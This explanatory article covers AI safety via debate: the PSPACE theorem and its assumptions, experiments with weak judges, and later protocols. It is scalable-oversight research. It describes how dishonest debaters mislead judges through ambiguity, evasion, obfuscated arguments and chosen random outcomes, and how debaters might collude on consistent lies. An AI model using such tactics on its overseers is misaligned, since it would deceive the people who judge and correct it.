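# AI Safety via Debate: What the PSPACE Theorem Assumes and What Experiments Have Tested

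## The debate proposal and what it claimed in 2018

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, usually a person, and the judge's verdict is the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They supported it with an informal argument, a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, and a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need.

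The debate proposal addresses the difficulty of supervising AI systems, which grows as tasks get harder. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate what is wanted and the system learns by imitation. For others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour but a viewer can still recognise success. For harder tasks a person can do neither. A web summary of OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives the examples of an agent that works on computer security and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. A flaw in such work may be too subtle for a person to notice, and then the system is rewarded for whatever looks right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common technique of training a model on people's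 ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

Debate is meant to get the missing help from AI itself. A person who would never have found a flaw may recognise it once another system points it out. But the criticism can also be wrong, so it must be open to criticism in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed structuring this series of criticisms as a contest.

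### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater wins exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

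The judge might follow an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Nothing else in the game rewards truth, so honesty benefits a debater only if it helps the debater win. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did to learn Go. Once training is over, they can stop the game after the second rule and use the answer.

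This game differs from a school debating contest in two ways. The debaters choose which answer to defend, so neither has to lie, and both may defend the same one. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, without replying to the rest.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge can compare two destinations but has not thought about every possible one, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them resigns, seeing nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind. It should not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about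 the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice between Alaska and Bali, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers, and the month of the year. The full case for an answer is a tree in which every claim branches into possible replies, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why one path might be enough. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments will win, she will have chosen her strongest attack on Bali, so its failure is evidence that her other attacks would have failed too. That evidence is weaker if she predicts badly, because she may have missed a better objection.

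### P, NP and PSPACE

To work out precisely how much debate could help a weak judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and compared forms of supervision to three classes of yes/no questions.

P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Whether a route of under ten miles connects two addresses is a question in P. A lecture from Gresham College (2026) explains why computer scientists use this boundary, with the example of an imaginary computer that performs one operation per millisecond. For an input of size 10, a method whose number of operations grows as the fifth power of the input size takes 100 seconds, and a method whose number of operations doubles with each added unit takes one second. At size 30, the first method takes under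 seven hours and the second takes more than twelve days.

NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Almost all computer scientists expect that P and NP are different, but this remains unproved.

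PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Reversi, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's, when the board can be any size. A computer can find out by working through all the possible games one at a time, keeping only the current game in memory. Each move fills a square, so a single game takes little memory to store, even though the number of possible games grows very quickly with the size of the board. Nobody knows of a short proof even for a "yes", since a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems*, PSPACE contains all of NP, which contains all of P, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger even than P.

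Irving and colleagues compare three kinds of judge by the problems each can solve. A judge who answers questions directly can solve problems in P. This corresponds to supervised learning, where the system imitates answers that people supply. A judge who checks a single system's answer can solve problems in NP. Their theorem concerns a judge who listens to two systems debate. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the correct answer. Optimal play means that each debater makes the best possible move at every turn, given the judge. The proof uses a known description of PSPACE in terms of alternating moves, much like those in Reversi.

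If something similar held for people, human supervision would no longer limit what a safely trained system could do. The only limits would be the models' capacity and developers' skill in training them. But the theorem lets one choose the judge to suit the problem, while developers who train AI on human verdicts have to work with people roughly as they are.

### The central claim and its reservations

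With human judges, the proposal depends on a claim beyond the theorem. Irving and colleagues state it as "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they see grounds for three further hopes.

One hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater would gain by changing strategy alone. Each would look for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. Another hope is that training can find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and stay near it. The last is that the resulting debaters are about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. This mainly concerns adoption, because developers would be less likely to use debate if it produced noticeably weaker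 systems.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They write that whether debate works with real systems and real people is an empirical question. They also note that their theorem assumes judges who are limited but make no errors, and debaters with unlimited computational power.

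"AI Safety via Debate" also lists many specific worries. People may believe whatever they want to hear, so a false opening statement that matches the judge's prejudice could survive any rebuttal. They may lose track of a debate of 100 statements even if they could check each step in isolation. A debate that narrows to a single dispute may also handle questions badly when they require weighing many pieces of evidence together. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two debaters could become honest and get out of practice at exposing lies, and then one of them could start lying again and win for a while.

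Irving and colleagues also address the objection that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that the obvious repair, having the judge reward both debaters for honesty, makes matters worse. Without a prior definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. The safety of the scheme therefore depends on the debaters being opponents. This explains why the repair fails, but it doesn't resolve the original worry in cases where deceiving the judge is easier than informing them.

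The proposal was not a complete safety method. OpenAI's summary excludes both adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and changes in conditions between training and use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a particular system is safe, and that argument also needs assumptions beyond the debate game itself.

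Within the game, the route from the theorem to a usable training method runs through five assumptions:

1. Enough computation: the debaters can afford to work out the arguments that the game requires of them. The theorem puts no limit on their computing power.
2. Optimal play: training produces debaters who make the best available move, or come close enough that the conclusion survives.
3. Honest equilibrium: given the actual judge, both debaters do best by telling the truth. In the theorem a suitable choice of judge secures this. With people it depends on the claim about lies and refutations.
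4. Reliable judge: whoever reads the debate reaches the right verdict once the dispute is simple enough, and does so without exploitable errors.
5. Enough rounds: the debate can run as long as the question demands. A round is one further turn of argument, such as a critique or a rebuttal, and the theorem lets the number of statements grow with the length of the question.

### How experiments measure debate

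Testing these claims requires questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Irving and Askell list further conditions for a fair test. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater can win simply because the lie is obvious. The judge must be able to check some facts, which rules out questions such as the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw. A full proof of the right answer should not fit within the debate's length limit, since the honest debater could then write it out and ignore the opponent. Human liars must not give themselves away by their tone of voice or by taking longer to reply.

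The debaters also need some advantage over the judge, and in 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested replacing superior reasoning with an information gap, in which the debaters see material that the judge does not. Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a science-fiction story and let the judge see only short quotations, so that each round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also kept the story from the judge when they trained models to debate.

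In a capability gap, the judge and debaters have the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created such gaps by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, logic and science questions. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, because the theorem is about judges who cannot do the reasoning. A judge who lacks the text can benefit from any genuine quotation, even if the reasoning around it is poor. Capability gaps are harder to measure, however. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use general benchmark rankings to show that their debater is stronger than their AI judges, and acknowledge that this measure is limited.

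Whether debate counts as a success depends heavily on what it is compared with. The most common baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst case of training on human feedback. A single AI or human expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opposing argument. Kenton and colleagues concede that this baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who believes every consultant will be right only half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer this as the cleaner baseline because nobody has to argue for a falsehood. However, a judge who believes everything then scores exactly as well as the consultant, so a gullible judge can appear to have good judgment if the consultant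 is capable.

The more demanding test compares debate with the judge answering alone. Under an information gap, the judge can answer alone either with or without the text. A judge without the text is close to guessing. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. The score of a judge who has the text shows how much of the gap debate has failed to close. Under a capability gap, the judge has the whole question from the start and may already do well, which leaves debate less room to help. Carro and colleagues make the comparison in each session by recording the judge's answer before and after the debate.

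Kenton and colleagues ran several of these comparisons side by side, and the results depended on what debate was compared with. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task. Judges who could not see the source article did better with debate than alone, but never as well as judges who had read it. On tasks with no hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

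Even a clear win on all these measures would leave a gap between experiment and theorem. Many studies, including this one, prompt existing models to debate without training them on the verdicts, while the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training has converged. Most also assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, although the original rules let both choose their answers. Irving and colleagues defend assigning answers in tests because honesty is the best strategy if the honest debater beats every possible liar. However, an experiment can test the honest debater only against the liars its designers find or train.

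## How the PSPACE theorem works

In the theorem, the judge is a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its input includes the debaters' messages, and it outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Irving and colleagues work out which questions H can settle as the debaters exchange more messages.

### From one program to a long debate

On its own, H reads a question q and outputs H(q), which is enough to answer the questions in P. For example, q might contain a logical formula, which joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", along with a value for each variable. H can substitute the values and work out whether the formula is true.

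The next case adds one debater, Alice, who tries to make H output 1 by sending it a message x. She can succeed if some x gives H(q, x) = 1, and the questions of this form make up NP. One example is whether any setting of the variables makes a given formula true. With 50 variables there are about a million billion settings, far too many for H to try, but H can easily check one that Alice sends. If her setting fails, either no setting works or Alice missed one that does. The theory rules out the second possibility by assuming optimal play.

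The next step is to add an opponent, Bob, who reads x and replies with y. He wants H to output 0. Alice can force a win if there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1. One question of this form is whether a given formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice sends a shorter formula, Bob looks for a setting of the variables on which the two formulas disagree, and H evaluates both on Bob's setting. Without Bob, H might have to compare them on every setting. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) traces a series of classes above NP, now known as the polynomial hierarchy, to this problem. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer were studying formulas that have no shorter equivalent in 1972, and they defined the classes because neither that problem nor its opposite seemed to belong to NP.

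Each further message moves the debate up one level. Irving and colleagues pair the levels with ways of training AI:

| Messages | Alice can force a win if | Class | Training analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning with one agent |
| 2 | there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | second level of the hierarchy | two-round games |
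| k (fixed) | the same, with k alternating "there is" and "for every" | level k of the hierarchy | k-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with the number of alternations growing with the length of q | PSPACE | games of variable length |

A debate format with four rounds stays at the fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy, however long the question is. As far as anyone knows, reaching PSPACE requires a number of rounds that can grow with the length of the question, though nobody has proved this. Fortnow explains that if the hierarchy contained all of PSPACE, then a single fixed level would contain all of it, which few complexity theorists expect.

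### A game with four outcomes

A very small debate shows what "Alice can force a win" means. Alice sends one bit, Bob sees it and sends one bit back, and H gives these verdicts:

| | Bob plays 0 | Bob plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice plays 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can solve the game by working backwards from Bob's move. If Alice plays 0, Bob replies with 1, H outputs 0, and Alice loses. If she plays 1, H outputs 1 whatever Bob does. So Alice plays 1 and wins, and the debate's answer is "yes". H sees only one pair of moves, so the top row of the table affects the result only because Alice considered it and avoided it.

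If the bottom-right verdict were 0 instead of 1, Bob could beat either of Alice's moves by playing 1, so the correct answer would be "no". But whether the debate reaches that answer depends on how well the debaters play. If Bob mistakenly plays 0, H outputs 1 and the debate gives the wrong answer, even though H applied its rule perfectly.

The order of moves matters too. If H outputs 1 exactly when the two bits match, Alice loses if she moves first but would win if she moved second. In logical terms, "there is an x such that for every y" is a stronger condition than "for every y there is an x".

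### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 extends this kind of game to polynomially many moves. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H and a number of rounds n, which grows polynomially with the length of the question, such that Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". Alice can force a win when there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on through all n messages, for which H outputs 1. Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two sentences, because a textbook theorem supplies both H and n.

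The textbook theorem concerns quantified Boolean formulas, which are logical formulas in which each variable has a "there is" or a "for every" in front of it. Such a formula can be read as a game where Alice sets the "there is" variables and tries to make the formula true, while Bob sets the others and tries to make it false. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that deciding whether these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time translation into it.

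The translation works by repeated halving. Suppose a program answers the question using m bits of memory, counting its current position in the code as part of the memory. The memory can be in at most 2^m different states. A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state loops forever, so if this program ever reaches "yes", it does so in fewer than 2^m steps. So Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to a "yes" state in fewer than 2^m steps.

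To defend the claim, Alice names the state of the memory at the halfway point. That splits her claim into two, one for each half of the run, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice names the state halfway through that half, Bob picks again, and after m halvings they disagree about a single step. H checks that step against the program's rules. With 1,000 bits of memory, the run could be far too long for any physical computer to finish, but the debate needs only 1,000 halvings.

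If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real halfway state every time, and Bob never gets a false claim to attack. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever state she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can then keep choosing a false half until he reaches a single illegal step.

UMass Amherst lecture notes show how a "for every" variable keeps the formula for Alice's claim short. The variable selects one of the claim's two halves, so the formula needs only one copy of the claim. Without it, the formula would spell out both halves, then both halves of each half, doubling in length at every level. After m levels it would be about as long as the computation it was meant to summarise. In the debate, Bob chooses the half, which keeps the exchange short.

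### Why debate cannot reach beyond PSPACE

Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate that has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge. It does this by searching one line of play at a time, the same method that solves Reversi. University of Washington lecture slides describe this method for games in general.

So some precisely defined questions are out of reach for any debate of this kind. Fortnow describes one that Meyer and Stockmeyer studied in 1972: whether two patterns describe the same set of strings. The patterns may include a squaring operation, which puts two copies of a pattern in a row, so seven nested squarings are enough to describe a string of 128 zeros. Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that answering this question takes an exponential amount of memory, so no debate of polynomial length before a polynomial-time judge can settle every case,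 however clever the debaters are.

The limit on length affects how hard a game is to solve. Checkers on a board of any size is PSPACE-complete if the number of turns has a polynomial limit. The ordinary rules impose no such limit, and J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that without one the problem is among the hardest in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

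Debates that stay within PSPACE can also run out of rounds. Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater admit ignorance and defend that claim. For example, in a debate about who wins a long game, Alice could argue that 100 moves are too few to decide it. The two would then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate.

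### An older theorem

Computer scientists knew the equivalence between games and PSPACE long before anyone applied it to AI. In their 1981 paper *Alternation*, which grew out of conference papers from 1976, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer introduced a machine with two kinds of branching. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one of its possible continuations accepts, and at others only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can do in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer can do with polynomial memory, and they noted the connection with winning strategies in games. In Fortnow's 2005 account, two players take turns writing down bits, and then a polynomial-time "judge" names the winner.

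Complexity theorists were using the word "debate" before the AI proposal. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined two candidates debating before a voter too busy to listen to more than a few sound bites. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker uses the general term "debate system" for a setup in which two debaters with unlimited computing power argue before a limited verifier, and credits the PSPACE equivalence to work from the 1970s and 1981. Irving and colleagues added the idea of using a person as the judge and training AI systems to debate.

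### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some limit to show how a weak judge can check a large calculation. A computer can test whether a single number is prime in polynomial time, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of digits in the limit.

The numbers from 1 to 16 include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to seven. Bob then picks the half where he thinks her figure is wrong.

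| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 for the number 9 and 0 for the number 10 | 9 |

Alice's final claim is that 9 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 9 = 3 × 3, and awards the debate to Bob.

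Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she could not have removed it, because if her total is wrong and her two figures add up to it, at least one of them is wrong. The same holds at each later split until only one number is left. If she had started with the true count of six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully. Bob could still have steered the debate to 9, but Alice would have said that it adds nothing to the count, and the judge would have agreed.

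The debate took four halvings because the range held 16, or 2^4, numbers. A range of 2^n numbers takes n halvings. For n = 200, the judge checks 200 additions and tests one number for primality. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the size of the range. For n = 200 that is about 10^30 steps, too many for the judge to do the count directly.

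The same procedure can check a long simulation, such as a model of a physical system. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the half Bob chose until they disagree about a single step.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

In the prime debate, the judge follows every halving. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a judge could skip. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the fewest bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must read to decide correctly when the honest debater plays well. The judge may use the bits already read to choose the next one.

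Their method is cross-examination. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Then Alice carries out the judge's reasoning on the judge's behalf. For questions of a given length, H is equivalent to a circuit of logic gates that each combine two bits into one, and Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. He can also point to the final output if it contradicts the verdict Alice needs. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and checks that gate.

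Specifying one gate in a circuit with m gates takes log₂ m bits. The judge then reads three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. A judge whose reasoning takes 1,024 gates therefore reads 13 bits. A polynomial-time judge has a circuit of polynomial size, so the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse, that logarithmic reading never solves more than polynomial-length debate can. If a judge reads ℓ bits, one after another, there are at most 2^ℓ places the judge could ever look. When ℓ is logarithmic, this number is polynomial, so one can cut the debate to polynomial length and describe the judge with a table of polynomial size. The problems a judge can decide by reading a logarithmic number of bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length piece of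 advice that may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

The same counting argument sets a minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must be able to look at any of those bits, which requires at least log₂ n readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a judge needs around 20 readings for a question a million bits long, but that is the minimum. The number their method requires depends on the size of the judge's circuit. With a trillion gates, it is 43, which is still a tiny fraction of the transcript.

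Condon and colleagues had already found that a verifier who samples the debate at random needs to read only a constant number of bits, however long the question is. The two results are compatible because the earlier one lets the verifier read the whole question without counting those bits, and allows it to sometimes be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when bits read from the question also count, choosing bits at random lowers the minimum number by at most about three.

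The result offers only limited help to human judges. The judge has to get every one of those readings right, since an error in a single bit of Bob's pointer leads to the wrong gate. Cross-examination also requires the judge's reasoning to be available in full as a circuit, so that Alice can write it out and Bob can find a fault in it. No such circuit exists for a person's judgement of an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems. They also leave open whether debates between real models need so little reading.

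### What the proof takes for granted

In Theorem 1, the judge can be different for each problem. For counting primes, the judge adds and tests for primality. For deciding who would win from a position in Go, the judge applies the rules and counts the score. One judge could work for every PSPACE problem if someone first translated each question into a quantified Boolean formula. But the translation requires an exact definition of the right answer as a computation, and nobody has one for most of the questions people would want AI to help with.

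With human judges, developers have no such choice, and the debate produces whichever answer can best be defended to the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call a judge valid if, for every question, exactly one answer has a defence that no reply can defeat. The definition does not require that answer to be true. In the four-outcome game, changing one verdict turned the answer from "yes" to "no". If that verdict had been a mistake, flawless play would have led to it, because Bob wins by finding it. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that judges above some threshold of ability would be good enough, but leave open whether people are above it.

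Halving also requires the computation to be deterministic. If a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose outcomes that look plausible at each step but are extremely unlikely together.

The theorem also does not cover training. It establishes that a winning strategy exists when the debaters know how the judge behaves. Lechner and colleagues point out that a learner may be unable to find that strategy, and they study debaters who must learn how the judge behaves from its verdicts. One of their examples has a single question with two possible answers. Alice proposes an answer and supports it with one of two arguments. If she uses the decisive argument, the judge returns the true answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other, the judge adopts the answer in Bob's reply. Neither debater knows in advance which argument is decisive or which answer is true.

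Suppose that Alice picks a combination of answer and argument at random and keeps it until she loses, and that Bob always repeats the answer she proposed. One time in four, Alice starts with the false answer and the indecisive argument. The judge agrees with her every time, so she never switches to the true answer. Bob's strategy is useless, but it satisfies the usual objective of minimising one's losses in the worst case. Against a perfect Alice he would lose every round whatever he did, so by that measure all his strategies are equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Under that objective he does best by contradicting Alice each time, and she settles on the true answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

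Optimal play is hard even when both debaters know exactly how the judge works. In the prime debate from 1 to 16, a Bob who could not count primes would have to guess which half was false at each of the four splits, so he would catch Alice one time in 16. With 64 splits, his chance would be less than one in ten billion billion. To do better, he needs to know the true counts, and for a large range that requires the enormous calculation that the judge avoids by using debate.

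The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the computation this requires doesn't affect the result. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI system will efficiently solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. They expect AI's advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world. Theorists have since designed debates for debaters with limited computing power, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes guarantees only for narrower classes of problems, such as those that can be broken into parts without making the answer too sensitive to small errors.

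## What honest play costs when computation is limited

The halving argument relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. To defend a true claim about a long computation, Alice has to name the actual memory state at the halfway point, and nobody knows a general way to find that state without running the computation. In a debate about 2^1,000 steps, an honest Alice may have to compute 2^999 of them before her first move. A dishonest Alice can write down any state she likes, leaving Bob to do the long computation.

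Randomness makes the honest side's position worse. Suppose a simulation includes 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports that every toss came up heads, which has a probability of about one in 10^30. Bob can challenge any toss, but the judge will find nothing wrong with it, because heads is an ordinary result for a single toss.

Irving and colleagues considered three replies to this trick. The first is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question. This makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem applies again, but they doubted that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small early differences have large effects later. Second, Bob could point to a statistic that chance alone would not produce, such as an unusual number of heads, but they did not believe that every misleading run contains one. Third, Bob could present another plausible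 run with a different outcome. A dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a fair sample, so they left the problem open.

### Human debates about physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. The team tried several kinds of question and settled on short conceptual problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one problem, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. The judge lacked the concepts to answer, which made this a capability gap.

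At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation. It dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates were still unreliable when capable, motivated judges questioned the debaters directly and spent about an hour on each debate. The team then aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. It changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them.

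The first problem was that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. In response, the team made the debates recursive. Each debater supported a claim with a few subclaims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with just one disputed objection. Whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

This made ambiguity more damaging. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. When either step was challenged, the debater used the meaning that made that step hold.

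The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge any contradiction. The copy would have no access to anything said after that point. Human debaters approximated this by replaying the debate from the disputed statement. Barnes and colleagues also proved that, when debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE.

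Cross-examination did not help with arguments that neither side fully understood. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction the distances had to be equal, because unequal distances would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go further. In the honest role, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

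By December 2020 the researchers had added further rules and begun screening judges for careful reasoning. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could still build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. They called these obfuscated arguments, meaning false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. They gave worked examples but did not report how often the tactic won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not tested this systematically.

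### An error nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that such a number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Encryption systems depend on how hard those factors are to find.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor below its square root, so she makes two subclaims:

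1. No prime factor lies below some number X.
2. No prime factor lies between X and the square root.

Alice chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side. Both debaters know that one subclaim is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. He guesses, and Alice splits the range he picks in the same way. After 20 splits, the chance that the factor is still in the disputed range is about one in a million, and the range is still far too large to search. Bob has almost certainly lost by the time they reach a single number that the judge can test.

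The theorem's proof fails here at the step where Bob chooses the false half of Alice's claim. The claim still has a false half, as the proof requires, but Bob cannot tell which half it is with limited computing power.

The prime-counting debate has the same weakness if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over long ones. Suppose Alice adds eight to the true total and spreads the excess evenly. Each halving leaves about half the excess in the range Bob challenges, so after three halvings Alice's count for that range is too high by about one. From then on, Bob has to guess which half contains the error, and if many halvings remain, he will probably end up challenging a correct count.

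The trick also works without numbers. To defend a false statement F, Alice can pick any statement A that seems about 50% likely and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. With a slightly more elaborate choice of statements, she can split each assertion again, and after ten levels exactly one of 1,024 statements is false.

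The judge cannot simply trust Bob's primality test, because Alice can reply that the proof behind it contains an error she cannot locate. Each debater then has a long argument and an opponent who insists that some unknown step is wrong. For RSA-2048, Barnes and Christiano think Bob could resolve this by explaining that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. In the physics debates, they saw no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

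They concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the computer checking the proof may make random choices. That is little more than a judge can reach without any debate. They had hoped that trained models would have clever internal shortcuts and that a debate could explain the relevant parts to the judge, but they came to think this was too optimistic.

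### Writing out the whole argument

Even if debate cannot settle harder questions, it can save the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a game to do this. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This resembles the later cross-examination of logic gates, but here a step can be a question to a person, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The debaters need to predict the person's answers, but nobody has to describe human judgement as a circuit.

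If the reasoning takes T steps and human answers are consistent, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, which is little more than the work of solving the problem. The judge consults human opinion a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the whole argument is written out and the honest debater can read through it to find the error. For questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the guarantee assumes that the honest debater already has the solution.

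The game also stops a liar from choosing the random outcomes. At each random step, Alice states the probability of an outcome, and the debaters then draw the outcome together. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. For a fair coin, contributions of 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3, which is below 0.5 and so counts as heads. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random, so Alice cannot choose to get 100 heads. She can still misstate a probability, but Bob can challenge it. For example, she might leave a study out of a review on caffeine and learning, and say that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

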